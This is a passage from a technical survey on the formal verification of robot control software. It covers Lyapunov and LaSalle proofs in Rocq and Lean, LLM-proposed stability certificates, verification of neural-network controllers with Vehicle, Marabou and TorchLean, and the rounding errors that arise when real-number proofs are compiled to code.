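V̇ is never positive, so the hanging position is stable. This doesn't yet show that the pendulum comes to rest there, because V̇ is also zero at the end of every swing, when ω is zero for an instant.

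### LaSalle's principle

LaSalle's invariance principle closes this gap. It needs a closed and bounded set K that the system never leaves, with V̇ ≤ 0 throughout K. The classical version, which Schmidt gives in lecture notes on the subject, then says where the system ends up:

```
E = {x ∈ K : V̇(x) = 0}
N = the largest invariant subset of E
Φ(t, x) approaches N as t → ∞,   for every x ∈ K
```

This is because V keeps falling but cannot fall below its minimum on K, so it approaches a limit. If the system keeps coming arbitrarily close to a state, V must equal that limit at the state and everywhere along the motion that starts there. V is therefore constant along that motion, so V̇ is zero.

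A pendulum at the end of a swing leaves E immediately, so that state is not in N. The only states in N are the two in which the pendulum can stay at rest, hanging down or balanced upside down. A pendulum with friction therefore approaches one of these two, and in practice nearly always the first. (K here is the set of states below some energy, with angles a full turn apart treated as the same.)

### Which way is up

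In September 2026, Affeldt, Ishiguro and colleagues applied both arguments to a humanoid's tilt estimator in *Formal verification of tilt estimation using the Rocq prover*. Mehdi Benallegue and colleagues had published the estimator in 2023 with a pen-and-paper proof. The tilt is the direction of the true vertical as seen from the robot's body, a vector of length 1. The estimator uses an accelerometer, a gyroscope (which measures how fast the body turns) and a sensor for the body's velocity.

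The estimator works in two stages. The first predicts the robot's velocity by subtracting gravity from the accelerometer readings. If the software subtracts gravity in the wrong direction, the predicted velocity drifts away from the measured one. The first estimate of the vertical is the difference between the two velocities, multiplied by a constant α and divided by the strength of gravity. The second stage produces another estimate, which always has length 1, whereas the first may not. This second estimate turns with the gyroscope readings and steadily towards the first estimate, the latter at a rate set by a constant γ.

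Let z₁ and z₂ be the errors of the two estimates, written in the coordinates of the room, and let e be the true vertical. The robot's own rotation then drops out of the equations:

```
z₁′ = −α z₁
z₂′ = γ (z₂ − z₁) S(e − z₂)²
```

By the first equation, z₁ halves every 0.69/α seconds. In the second, e − z₂ is the estimated vertical, and S(a) is the matrix that computes a cross product with a. If a has length 1, multiplying a vector by S(a)² removes the part along a and reverses the rest. Once z₁ is negligible, the equation is really about one angle φ, between the estimated vertical and the true one:

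```
φ′ = −γ sin φ
```

So the error shrinks unless φ is exactly 0° or 180°. With γ = 1 per second, an error of 90° falls to 1° in 4.7 seconds. An error of 179° takes twice as long, because it changes very slowly at first.

#### The two equilibria

The system is at rest at (0, 0), where both estimates are right, and at (0, 2e), where the second estimate is e − 2e = −e. At (0, 2e), the estimated vertical points straight down, which is the largest possible error in direction. A balance controller using this estimate would treat an upright robot as if it were upside down. The slightest disturbance would normally move the system away from this equilibrium, just as it would tip over the pendulum balanced upside down.

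The Lyapunov function adds up the two squared errors:

```
V = ‖z₁‖²/2α + ‖z₂‖²/2γ
```

Write p for the length of z₁ and q for the length of the horizontal part of z₂. Benallegue and colleagues' bound on the rate of change then comes to:

```
V̇ ≤ −(p² − pq + q²) = −(p − q/2)² − ¾q²
```

V̇ is never positive, and it is zero only if p and q are both zero. The first estimate is then exact and the second points straight up or down, so V̇ is zero only at the two equilibria. Calculating V̇ and proving its sign takes about 130 lines in Rocq.

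LaSalle's principle now shows that the errors approach the pair of equilibria. In principle they could still wander back and forth between the two, so the proof needs another step. The states that a continuous, bounded motion keeps returning to form a connected set, and two separate points are not connected, so there can be only one of them. Affeldt and colleagues thus get the following theorem, in simplified notation:

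```
‖e − z₂‖ = 1 at the start   →   (z₁, z₂) → (0, 0)   or   (z₁, z₂) → (0, 2e)
```

The condition on the left only requires the second estimate to start with length 1. It always does, so the theorem covers every physically meaningful starting point.

They also proved that (0, 0) is Lyapunov stable, so a system that starts close enough to it stays close. Since the system has to converge to one of the two equilibria, it converges to the right one. V equals 2/γ at the wrong equilibrium and never increases, so a system that starts with V below 2/γ cannot end there. If the predicted velocity starts out equal to the measured one, the first estimate is zero and z₁ has length 1. If α and γ are also equal, any second estimate that starts within 120° of the true vertical converges to it.

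#### What is still only on paper

Nobody has yet formalised either of two further claims in the original paper. The first is that almost every starting point leads to the correct estimate. The second is that engineers can choose α and γ to make convergence as fast as they like on any closed and bounded set of starting points that excludes the wrong equilibrium. Formalising them requires mathematics that the Rocq development lacks, including a theory of the paths that lead away from an unstable equilibrium.

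The second claim is important in practice. The Rocq theorem does not limit how long the estimate can take to become accurate, and an estimate that takes a minute would not help a robot that can fall over in a second. The theorem also assumes exact sensor readings and an estimator that runs continuously, whereas the real program updates at intervals and rounds its numbers. Affeldt and colleagues treat sensor calibration and program correctness as separate matters.

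### Ten thousand lines of foundations

The development has 9,997 lines, plus 517 for LaSalle's principle, which Affeldt and colleagues adapted from earlier work. Only about a fifth of the development deals with tilt.

| Subject | Lines |
|---|---|
| Differential equations | 5,439 |
| The tilt estimator: model, stability and convergence | 2,151 |
| Additions to libraries for analysis and robot geometry | 1,487 |
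| General stability theory | 920 |

Differential equations take up such a large share because a theorem about where a solution ends up is of little use unless the solution lasts long enough and is the only one. Engineers usually take both for granted, but either can fail. If x′ = x² and x starts at 1, the solution is 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite after one second. If x′ = 2√|x| and x starts at 0, then x may stay at 0 or grow as t², and the equation doesn't determine which.

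Affeldt and colleagues therefore proved three general theorems. The first gives a unique solution for a short time, provided that f satisfies a Lipschitz condition, meaning that its values at two nearby states differ by at most a constant k times the distance between the states. The second extends the solution to all future time if it cannot leave a closed and bounded set. For the tilt estimator, the Lyapunov function provides this set, because V never rises above its starting value. The third theorem limits how fast two solutions y and z can separate:

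```
‖y(t) − z(t)‖ ≤ ‖y(0) − z(0)‖ · e^(kt)
```

*A Formal Proof in Coq of LaSalle's Invariance Principle* (Cohen and Rouhling, 2017) proves a slightly improved version of the principle. It assumes that solutions exist, are unique and depend continuously on where they start, because Cohen and Rouhling had no theorems from which to prove this. *A Formal Proof in Coq of a Control Function for the Inverted Pendulum* (Rouhling, 2018) applies the principle to a standard test problem for controllers, bringing a pendulum upright and keeping it there. Affeldt and colleagues reused the 2017 proof and proved all of its assumptions for the tilt equations. Their work on differential equations was new mainly to Rocq, since Isabelle/HOL already had comparable theorems and numerical methods verified with them.

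The geometry has a longer history. In 2017, Affeldt and Cyril Cohen published a Coq library for robot arms. Its main problem was forward kinematics, which means computing the position of the hand from the angles of the joints. For an arm that moves in a plane and has two links of lengths L₁ and L₂, the answer is short:

```
x = L₁ cos θ₁ + L₂ cos(θ₁ + θ₂)
y = L₁ sin θ₁ + L₂ sin(θ₁ + θ₂)
```

If a two-link arm has links of 50 and 40 cm and joint angles of 30° and 60°, its hand is 43 cm along and 65 cm up. In three dimensions, each joint contributes a rotation and a shift, and it is easy to multiply them in the wrong order or mix up two sets of coordinates. The library originally covered only stationary arms. A walking humanoid's orientation changes constantly, so Affeldt and colleagues added time-varying rotation matrices and rules for differentiating them. Others had used HOL4 to analyse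 how an arm's joint speeds determine the speed of its hand.

### A control library in Lean

Doll and Shames, whose July 2026 library builds control theory on mathlib, chose a more abstract definition of stability. Slightly adapted, it reads:

```lean
def IsStableOn (l : Filter X) (Φ : ι → X → X) (I : Set ι) : Prop :=
  ∀ U ∈ l, ∃ W ∈ l, ∀ t ∈ I, ∀ x ∈ W, Φ t x ∈ U
```

A filter is a family of sets with a few simple properties. If l is the family of all neighbourhoods of x₀ and I is the set of times t ≥ 0, the definition requires that for every neighbourhood U there is a neighbourhood W such that a system that starts in W stays in U. This is Lyapunov stability again, with U and W in place of ε and δ.

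The abstract version covers more cases. If l contains the neighbourhoods of a set K, the definition can describe a robot that should stay near a line on the floor rather than near one point. Time can also be counted in discrete steps. The matching Lyapunov theorem doesn't require Φ to be continuous, so it applies to a walking robot whose speed changes abruptly when a foot hits the ground. Its proof mostly concerns the regions where V is at most some constant. These regions shrink to K, and since V never increases, a system that starts in one of them stays in it.

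The theorem takes Φ as given. At the time of the paper, mathlib had no theorem guaranteeing that solutions exist for all future time, so Doll and Shames could not give a complete proof, without `sorry`, that an equilibrium of a differential equation is stable. Affeldt and colleagues filled this gap in Rocq two months later, but their theorems cannot be used directly in Lean.

#### Loops with a small gain

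The library's other main result concerns parts that affect each other in a circle, as the braking controller and the position estimator did in the first section. Suppose each part limits how much it amplifies its input:

```
‖output up to time t‖ ≤ γ · ‖input up to time t‖ + β
```

The small-gain theorem states that if two such parts form a loop and γ₁γ₂ < 1, disturbances from outside have a bounded effect on the whole loop. Let u₁ and u₂ be the inputs of the two parts and d₁ and d₂ the disturbances added to them. Each input is a disturbance plus or minus the other part's output, so

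```
‖u₁‖ ≤ ‖d₁‖ + γ₂‖u₂‖ + β₂
‖u₂‖ ≤ ‖d₂‖ + γ₁‖u₁‖ + β₁
```

Substituting the second line into the first and collecting the terms with u₁ gives

```
(1 − γ₁γ₂)‖u₁‖ ≤ ‖d₁‖ + γ₂(‖d₂‖ + β₁) + β₂
```

If γ₁ is 0.5, γ₂ is 0.8 and the only nonzero term on the right is a disturbance d₁ of size 1, then the size of u₁ is at most 1/0.6, or about 1.7. If γ₁γ₂ is 1 or more, the inequality doesn't bound u₁.

Textbooks usually assume that the loop's equations have exactly one solution for every disturbance. Doll and Shames dropped this assumption by proving the bound for all signals that satisfy the equations. This makes the theorem more general and its proof easier to formalise, but the theorem is vacuously true if no signals satisfy the equations.

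### A lemma that holds almost surely

Estimators and controllers depend on models, and engineers often fit these models to measurements. The lemma about recovering noise that Mejari and colleagues corrected comes from a textbook on this subject. Its proof reorders an infinite double sum, and in their counterexample the terms of this sum at time 0 are all 1 or −1. Taken in the original order, they give

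```
(1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + …  =  0
```

while the order in the textbook's proof gives

```
1 + (−1 + 1) + (−1 + 1) + …  =  1
```

The order of summation does not affect the result if the sum of the absolute values of all the terms is finite. For noise with a finite variance λ, the expected value of that sum is at most √λ multiplied by two constants that depend only on the filters. The expected value would be infinite if the sum were infinite with positive probability, so the sum is finite with probability one, or "almost surely". The lemma therefore holds almost surely.

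Lean rejected the unjustified reordering but did not find the counterexample. Mejari and colleagues wrote the Lean code with help from Claude Code, an AI assistant, and checked that the formal statements matched the textbook's.

They also proved that if a model predicts a machine's next output as a weighted sum of recent inputs and outputs, as is common, then two different sets of weights cannot give the same predictions for every signal. If they did, they would agree on a signal that is zero except for a single pulse. With a suitably timed pulse, the prediction is just one of the weights (possibly with a minus sign), so every weight would have to match. The theorem compares predictions for all possible signals, so it does not guarantee that an hour of noisy data from a real robot is enough to find the weights.

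### Certificates from an untrusted search

The hard part of Lyapunov's method is finding the Lyapunov function V. There is no general recipe for this, but checking a candidate means verifying a set of inequalities. A Lyapunov function therefore serves as a certificate of stability, and its validity does not depend on whether it came from an expert, a numerical program or a guess.

Barrier certificates do the same job for safety. A barrier is a function B of the state that satisfies three conditions:

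```
B ≥ 0   in every starting state
B < 0   in every unsafe state
B′ > 0  wherever B = 0
```

The system can reach an unsafe state only if B falls through 0, but B is always increasing when it equals 0. The region B ≥ 0 is therefore an invariant, like those in the collision proofs.

Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, had a language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, propose Lyapunov functions and barriers, and where necessary a controller too. One of their examples has two state variables and two control inputs u₀ and u₁, each limited to between −1 and 1:

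```
x₁′ = x₂ + u₀
x₂′ = −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₁
```

The system starts within 0.6 of the origin and must stay out of a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The model proposed

```
B  = 1 − x₁² − x₂²
u₀ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²),   u₁ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²)
```

Most of the conditions are easy to check. The controls never exceed ½ in size. B is at least 0.64 in the starting region and negative in the unsafe disc, which is more than 1.8 from the origin. The remaining condition is that B rises everywhere on the circle x₁² + x₂² = 1. The controls add at least 1 to B′ there, the cosine term never lowers it, and the other terms lower it by at most 0.7, so B′ is at least 0.3.

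#### Solvers first, then Lean

The software first tests each candidate on a few thousand sample states, which quickly exposes many bad candidates. It then sends most conditions to SMT solvers, programs that decide whether any numbers satisfy a given formula. Each formula describes a violation of a condition, so the condition holds if the solver shows that no numbers satisfy the formula. If the solver finds a violation, the language model receives it and generates another candidate.

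In the example, solvers settled everything except the condition on the circle. Two of the four solvers could not handle the cosine, one required limits on the variables, and the last ran out of time after 30 seconds. The language model then tried to write a proof in Lean, and the kernel accepted its third attempt. The model could change only the proof, not the statement.

Cao and colleagues also compiled a benchmark of 105 problems, 80 of them from earlier publications. It includes pendulums and quadrotors, as well as systems with up to ten state variables. The model could try up to five candidates for each problem, within a limit of 40 minutes.

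| Task | What the certificate must establish | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | The system stays near, or converges to, an equilibrium | 21 of 26 |
| Region of attraction | Every start in a given set leads to the equilibrium | 8 of 12 |
| Invariant set | The system never leaves some set without unsafe states | 7 of 13 |
| Safety | No start in a given set leads to an unsafe state | 45 of 54 |
| All | | 81 of 105 (77%) |

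The model solved 66 of the 80 published problems but only 15 of the 25 that Cao and colleagues added, which tend to have more variables or limits on the controls. Without any feedback, its first candidates solved 63 problems. Most failures were due to timeouts or badly formed output, so they do not show that no certificate exists.

At least one of five earlier tools could be applied to 51 of the problems. Together the tools solved 19 of these, but only 11 of the solutions passed a strict check. Many such tools relax the conditions, for example by ignoring a small region around the equilibrium, where V and V̇ are both so close to zero that they are hard to check numerically. Ignoring this region leaves unproven how the robot behaves where it is supposed to settle.

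#### How much Lean checked

Of the 296 conditions behind the 81 solutions, SMT solvers settled 253 and Lean settled 43. For 52 of the solutions, the solvers, which are large programs without a small kernel, settled every condition. Cao and colleagues later used Lean to check all the conditions of all 81 certificates. Lean succeeded for 64 of them, taking almost ten minutes on average, whereas the solvers took less than four seconds for those they could check. An engineer working on a safety-critical robot would probably accept the longer wait.

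Lean also checked the general theorems stating that the conditions imply stability or safety. These theorems assume that the system has exactly one solution for all future time. In the example, the barrier keeps the state inside a disc of radius 1, so the existence theorem by Affeldt and colleagues would justify this assumption, but someone would first have to prove it in Lean.

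## Neural networks inside a verified robot

The controller that a language model proposed in the last section consisted of two short formulas, which Lean could unfold and reason about. A trained neural network is also a formula, but a very long one. It has nodes arranged in layers. Each node computes a weighted sum of values from the layer before and, in the commonest design, replaces a negative result with zero. This last step is the function ReLU(x) = max(x, 0). Training chooses the weights. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, use a toy network with two inputs and one output:

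```
v₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂)
v₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
y  = 2v₂ − v₁
```

The proofs in earlier sections relied on intermediate facts, such as Bob reaching the gate with every usable spanner. Few such facts are available for a network, because usually no single node represents the distance to a wall or the speed of the wind. A proof about a network therefore has to work through cases. Each ReLU either passes its input on or returns zero, so 300 of them give up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰.

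*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) reports that the largest network anyone had verified entirely inside a proof assistant had a few hundred nodes. Specialised solvers had handled networks with up to millions of nodes. Like the SMT solvers in the last section, these solvers search for a violation, here an input for which the network breaks the required property.

### Dividing the proof

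A solver knows nothing about roads or wind, though, and a proof assistant copes badly with large networks. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, therefore split the work in two:

```
ψ(N)   ∧   ∀f. ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(W(S(f)))
```

N is the trained network, S is the ordinary software around it, and W is the physical model, so W(S(N)) is the complete system. Φ is the safety property the system should have, and ψ is a property of the network alone. The solver proves that N has the property ψ. The proof assistant is used to prove that the system is safe with any function f that has the property ψ. Substituting N for f gives Φ(W(S(N))).

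Because f can be any function, the second proof doesn't depend on the network's internals. If engineers retrain the network, they only have to run the solver again. The hard part is finding a ψ that is strong enough to imply safety and that the network can satisfy. Networks often fail to learn such a property from data alone, so the training usually has to take ψ into account too.

Daggitt and colleagues developed Vehicle, a language in which an engineer writes ψ once. Vehicle translates ψ into a training objective, queries for the solver Marabou, and definitions for a proof assistant. The network in their main example expects inputs between 0 and 1, so the software converts a position x in metres to (x + 4)/8. Vehicle accounts for this conversion, so the engineer can still write ψ in metres.

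### A car in a crosswind

The example goes back to a 1990 paper by Boyer, Green and Moore. A car drives along a straight road 6 m wide while a crosswind pushes it sideways. Its position p is its distance from the centre line, so it is on the road when |p| ≤ 3. At each step, the wind speed w, the position p, the sensor reading s and the car's own sideways velocity v change as follows:

```
w′ = w + δ            with |δ| ≤ 1
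p′ = p + v + w′
s′ = p′ + e′          with |e′| ≤ 0.25
v′ = v + f(s′, s)
```

The wind can become arbitrarily strong, as long as it never shifts by more than 1 m/s in one step. The controller f sees only the current and the previous sensor reading. Boyer, Green and Moore wrote theirs by hand, and Imandra, an industrial prover, has a tutorial that proves it keeps the car within 3 units of the centre line. Daggitt and colleagues replaced it with a network that must have this property ψ:

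```
|x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25   ⇒   |f(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25
```

Here x is the current reading and y is the previous one. The expression 2x − y equals x + (x − y), which is where the car would be next if it repeated its last movement. ψ requires the controller's correction to bring this forecast to within 1.25 m of the centre line. If the readings are 1 m and then 2 m, the forecast is 3 m, and the output must lie between −4.25 and −1.75.

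To prove that the car stays on the road for ever, we can use this invariant:

```
|p| ≤ 3   and   |s − p| ≤ 0.25   and   |p + v + w| < 2
```

The sum p + v + w is the car's next position if the wind does not shift. All four quantities start at zero, so the invariant holds at the start. Suppose it holds at some step. The wind shifts by at most 1, so the next position p′ is within 3 m of the centre line, and the new reading is within 3.25 m. The old reading was too, so ψ applies to the pair. The third part of the invariant still needs a proof for the new state. Since v + w′ is the distance p′ − p that the car has just moved,

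```
p′ + v′ + w′  =  f(s′, s) + 2p′ − p
              =  (f(s′, s) + 2s′ − s) − 2e′ + e
```

where e = s − p is the previous sensor error. By ψ, the bracket is smaller than 1.25 in size. The errors contribute at most 0.5 + 0.25, so the total is below 2 and the invariant holds again.

These numbers leave no margin, since 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 is exactly 3. With sensor errors of up to 0.3 m, the sum would be 3.15 m and the argument would fail.

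In an earlier *Vehicle* paper, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022) used a network with over 20,000 nodes. Marabou proved ψ in about 20 seconds on an ordinary laptop, and Agda checked the induction. They admit that the network was far bigger than the task required. The formula f(x, y) = y − 2x satisfies ψ by a wide margin. But the network's size shows that the method doesn't require the network to fit inside the proof assistant. The 2026 paper repeats the proof in Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra.

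Other tools analyse the network and its surroundings together by computing, step by step, which states the system can reach. They don't need the hand-written induction, which covers every step, but Daggitt and colleagues note that these tools rarely get beyond a few hundred steps.

### A device that doses an antibiotic

The crosswind model moves in discrete steps, but a robot's body moves continuously, so Daggitt and colleagues also verified a continuous system in Rocq. The system is a medical device, but as in a robot controlled by a neural network, the network acts at intervals on something that changes continuously. It receives a patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and chooses a dose of the antibiotic vancomycin. The drug concentration must never exceed a safe limit.

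The standard equation for the concentration at time t after a dose D is

```
C(D, t) = D·kₐ / (V·(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))
```

where kₐ is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug, kₑ the rate at which it eliminates it, and V the volume of blood. The concentration rises, peaks at the time t* = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ), and then falls. The property ψ requires that the concentration just before a dose plus the new dose's own peak C(D, t*) is at most the limit. With the paper's values (kₐ = 4.5, kₑ = 3.5, V = 10 and a limit of 30), a dose of D adds at most about 0.0415·D. If the concentration is 20, the network may therefore give up to about 241 units.

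The proof is by induction on the number of doses. It assumes that doses are at least t* apart, so when a new dose is given, the drug from every earlier dose is past its peak and falling. From then on, the earlier doses contribute at most what they did at that moment, and the new dose contributes at most its peak. By ψ, the total stays within the limit.

This proof takes more mathematics than the car's, which needs only addition and comparison. Finding the peak requires derivatives, exponentials and logarithms. The total concentration also involves a maximum of functions, so Daggitt and colleagues had to add a theorem about differentiating maxima to Rocq's analysis library. Marabou can't work with t*, which may be irrational, so they gave it fractions just above and below the two exponentials at t* and proved in Rocq that these bounds are right. The proof has about 1,200 lines and uses about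 200 library definitions and lemmas. Agda would have been a poor choice because its standard library has no standard version of the real numbers.

The network has hidden layers of 128 and 64 nodes and was meant only to show that some network can satisfy ψ. The theorem limits overdoses but does not show that the treatment works, since a network that always gave a tiny dose would also be safe.

### Trusting the solver's answer

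In the file that Vehicle writes for the crosswind car in Rocq, the network and its property look like this:

```
Parameter controller : InputVector -> OutputVector.
Axiom safe : forall x, safeInput x -> safeOutput x.
```

The first line declares a function without defining it, and the second assumes ψ. Rocq's kernel checks neither the network nor Marabou's reasoning. Isabelle/HOL makes the same assumption more visible, because there it becomes a premise of each theorem instead of a global axiom. In every prover, the safety of the actual car depends on the following:

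- Marabou's answer is correct.
- Vehicle gave the solver and the proof assistant the same property.
- The car runs the network that Marabou checked. Vehicle stores a fingerprint of the network file to detect changes.
- Rounding on the car's processor does not push the output outside the bound.

A wrong answer from Marabou wouldn't make Rocq's logic inconsistent here, because some functions do satisfy ψ. The theorem would be about one of those functions rather than the network in the car.

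The dosing device falls slightly short on the second point, because the property the solver checked is not quite the one the theorem assumes. Marabou has trouble with strict inequalities, so Daggitt and colleagues adapted the property. When the concentration is above 99% of the limit, the exported file requires only that the dose be below 0.001. At exactly the limit, a dose of 0.0005 passes this test but takes the concentration about 0.00002 too high, which ψ forbids, although no patient would notice the difference.

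Rounding is a more serious concern. Most solvers reason about exact numbers, but both the solver and the robot calculate with rounded ones. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Jia and Rinard, who exploited numerical errors to refute claims about a network's robustness.

### Solvers that justify their answers

If a solver finds a faulty input, anyone can confirm it by running the network on that input, but if the solver reports that none exists, it has to supply a certificate that others can check. Another option is to prove the solver itself correct, but *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes this as often intractable because solvers are complex programs built for speed.

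For Marabou, the certificate is a tree of cases. Each branching splits a ReLU into its two cases, and each leaf shows that the remaining linear conditions contradict each other. Take the toy network with both inputs between 0 and 1, and the claim that y never reaches 4. In the case where v₂ is zero, the certificate tells the checker to add up three bounds, with the first one doubled:

```
2·(0 − v₂) + (v₁ − 0) + (y − 4)  ≥  0
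2v₂ − v₁ − y                     =  0     (the network's last layer)
```

Adding the two lines gives −4 ≥ 0, which is impossible. In the other case v₂ is at most 1, and the same sum gives −2 ≥ 0. The solver had to find the multipliers, but checking them takes only arithmetic. By the Farkas lemma, suitable multipliers exist whenever such a set of linear conditions has no solution.

The tree can be very large. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) explains that short certificates cannot exist for all networks unless the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal. The first checker for these certificates was also written in C++ and rounded its numbers, so rounding errors could in principle affect its results too.

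Desmartin and colleagues wrote a new checker in Imandra that uses exact arithmetic. They proved that when it accepts a leaf, the conditions there have no solution, and that the two cases of a ReLU cover every possibility. They had not yet combined these results into a theorem about the whole checker. They tested it on 90 certificates for a network that steers a TurtleBot 3 robot without a map. It accepted them all but took 106 seconds on average, compared with 0.05 seconds for the C++ version. They blame much of the difference on data structures chosen to make the proofs easier.

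*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) also relies on exact fractions, and its certificates for separate steps can be combined. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls for building verified checkers into languages such as Vehicle. The 2026 Vehicle paper lists this as future work, so ψ remains an assumption in both of its examples.

### Networks defined in Lean

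TorchLean instead defines the network itself in Lean. Its programs resemble those in PyTorch, the usual library for training networks. The type of each array includes its dimensions, so Lean rejects a program that adds arrays of incompatible shapes. Lean can evaluate the same definition with exact real numbers, a bit-by-bit model of 32-bit arithmetic, or intervals.

Intervals give the simplest proofs about a network. If both inputs of the toy network lie between 0 and 1, then v₁ lies between 0 and 3, v₂ between 0 and 1, and y between −3 and 2. This proves y < 4 without splitting any cases. The true maximum of y is only 1, because v₂ can't be 1 while v₁ is 0, but the intervals don't record this dependence. In a deep network, the resulting overestimates add up. CROWN gives tighter bounds by bounding each node with linear functions of earlier ones, which preserves some of the dependence between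 nodes.

George and colleagues tried both methods on 30 safety questions about a network that reads handwritten digits. Intervals settled none and CROWN settled six. An external program settled 13, but its results count only once Lean has rechecked them. CROWN's six results are weaker than an ordinary Lean theorem, because the checking program used the processor's rounded arithmetic, whose results Lean's kernel cannot check.

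| Work | Network | Task | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daggitt and colleagues, 2022 | Over 20,000 nodes | Marabou proves ψ for the car | About 20 s |
| Desmartin and colleagues | TurtleBot 3 navigation | Verified core checks one certificate | 106 s on average |
| George and colleagues | 64 inputs, 10 outputs, no hidden layer | Lean program checks one digit image | 0.032 ms on average |
| George and colleagues | Handwritten digits | Lean program settles 6 of 30 questions with CROWN | 22.6 s in all |
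| George and colleagues | Controller 100 nodes wide | One round of refinement in 32-bit arithmetic | 1,212 s |

The last row is for a controller trained together with a Lyapunov function. Python completed the same round of refinement in 0.015 seconds, about 80,000 times faster than the Lean version. TorchLean can use a graphics processor to speed up other work, but the proofs do not cover the code for it.

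### Learning algorithms and learned policies

Some theorems are about how a robot learns, and it is easy to mistake them for theorems about what it has learned. In reinforcement learning, a robot tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. If the probabilities of all outcomes are known, value iteration finds the best policy by repeatedly updating an estimate U(s) of the future reward from each state s:

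```
U(s)  ←  max over actions a of  [ reward(s, a) + γ · average of U(s′) ]
```

The average is over the possible next states s′, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If two tables of estimates differ by at most d, after an update they differ by at most γd. All starting estimates therefore converge to the same table. With γ = 0.9, the error falls below 1% of its original size after 44 updates.

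Researchers have checked this convergence proof in Coq. In Lean, they have proved that Q-learning, which estimates the values from experience instead of known probabilities, converges with probability one. The proof applies if the robot keeps trying every action in every state forever and its updates shrink at a suitable rate.

Neither theorem covers the policy a robot has after training, because training stops after finitely many steps and a robot with many sensors normally stores its estimates in a neural network rather than a table. Even an optimal policy is optimal only for the given reward. If the reward subtracts 10 points for a collision and 20 for a late delivery, an optimal policy may hit something to avoid being late.

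TorchLean also includes a proof that backpropagation, the usual way to work out how each weight affects a network's error, computes the exact derivative in real arithmetic. The proof requires extra conditions where a function such as ReLU has a corner. Training with correct derivatives can still produce an unsafe controller.

For small problems, a theorem about the algorithm can establish properties of the policy it returns. The verified Isabelle/HOL algorithms by Schäffeler and Abdulaziz, mentioned in the section on task plans, return policies with a proved level of performance, provided the model's probabilities are right. For a network, it is usually more practical to ignore the training and prove ψ about the trained network, as Vehicle does.

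### What a camera should see

The car's network has two inputs, both in metres, so a person could write down what it should do. A network that detects pedestrians has thousands of pixels as inputs. Its specification would have to require it to report a pedestrian whenever the image shows one, but nobody has a formal definition of "there is a pedestrian" in terms of pixels. Anyone who had one could program it directly instead of training a network. A faster solver wouldn't help, because it would have no property to prove.

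A common substitute is robustness, a numerical condition requiring that small changes to an image don't change the network's answer. George and colleagues certified it for 318 of 360 test images of digits, with changes of up to 0.02 in each of the 64 inputs. The network classified 349 of the 360 correctly. But robustness only covers images very close to ones that people have already labelled. A photograph of a pedestrian with an umbrella, taken from behind, may not be close enough to any of them to be covered.

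Another approach is to specify the perception system's error without describing the images. The crosswind proof assumes that the sensor is never off by more than 0.25 m, and the collision proofs by Mitsch and colleagues allow a measured position to be wrong by Δp. A proof assistant can use such a bound directly because it is about the world, and the theorems show that the bound is enough for safety. Proving that a camera meets it is a separate task, which would need a description of every image the camera could take from a given position, in any light and weather.

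In practice, engineers have to support the contract with measurements. If 3,000 independent test images all give errors below 0.25 m, engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than one image in 1,000 would exceed that limit, provided the robot later works in similar conditions. That still permits occasional bad readings, but the crosswind theorem assumes there are none. A weaker contract could allow isolated bad readings, but then the controller needs a new proof. A missed pedestrian is hard to express as an error in metres, so a contract for a detector would need a condition such as "the detector reports any person within 5 m at least once in every ten images".

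Some robots can avoid relying on a neural network to recognise obstacles. The collision theorems require the distance to an obstacle and a limit on its speed, but not its identity, and a laser scanner can measure the distance without recognising the obstacle. The robot then has to treat a cardboard box as cautiously as a child, and the scanner may miss a glass door. A later section describes a separate program that brakes when a network gives a dangerous command. That program also depends on perception, because it needs the obstacle's position to determine whether a command is dangerous.

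## From real-number formulas to compiled code

The collision proofs use real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. A robot's processor usually stores each number as a double, a 64-bit format with about 16 significant decimal digits, and rounds the result of every calculation to a nearby double. Neither 0.1 nor 0.2 can be stored exactly as a double, and a processor that adds them gets 0.30000000000000004.

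Suppose a robot may drive on only if an obstacle is more than 0.3 m away. A doorway is 0.1 m ahead, and the obstacle is 0.2 m beyond it. The distance is exactly 0.3 m, so the robot must brake. But the computed sum is slightly larger than the double closest to 0.3, so the program lets the robot drive on.

An error this small would not cause an accident, but the safety theorem only covers robots that brake whenever the exact formula requires it. Errors can also add up in a longer calculation. They are much larger with 32-bit numbers, where a single subtraction that gives a distance of about 10 km can be off by half a millimetre.

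ROSCoq, a Coq framework for robots, avoids rounding by computing with exact real numbers. Exact arithmetic can be very slow, though. *Dandelion* (2022), a checker for approximations of functions such as sine, stored numbers as fractions in HOL4, and these grew so large that a single multiplication could take six hours. VeriPhy uses whole numbers of limited size instead. A third option is to keep ordinary doubles and prove that their rounding errors can't make an unsafe situation look safe.

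### The stopping-distance check in HELIX

Zaliva, Zakowski and colleagues (2025) took this third option in *HELIX* for the passive-safety condition, which sets how far a robot must be from a moving obstacle. They compiled the condition inside Coq to LLVM code, a low-level form that many compilers translate into machine code for different processors. If the compiled check fails, the robot makes an emergency stop.

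They first grouped the terms of the condition by powers of the robot's speed v:

```
P  = a₂v² + a₁v + a₀                       (distance needed)
D  = max(|xᵣ − xₒ|, |yᵣ − yₒ|)             (distance available)

a₂ = 1/(2b)
a₁ = V/b + ε(A/b + 1)
a₀ = (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εV)

safe if P < D
```

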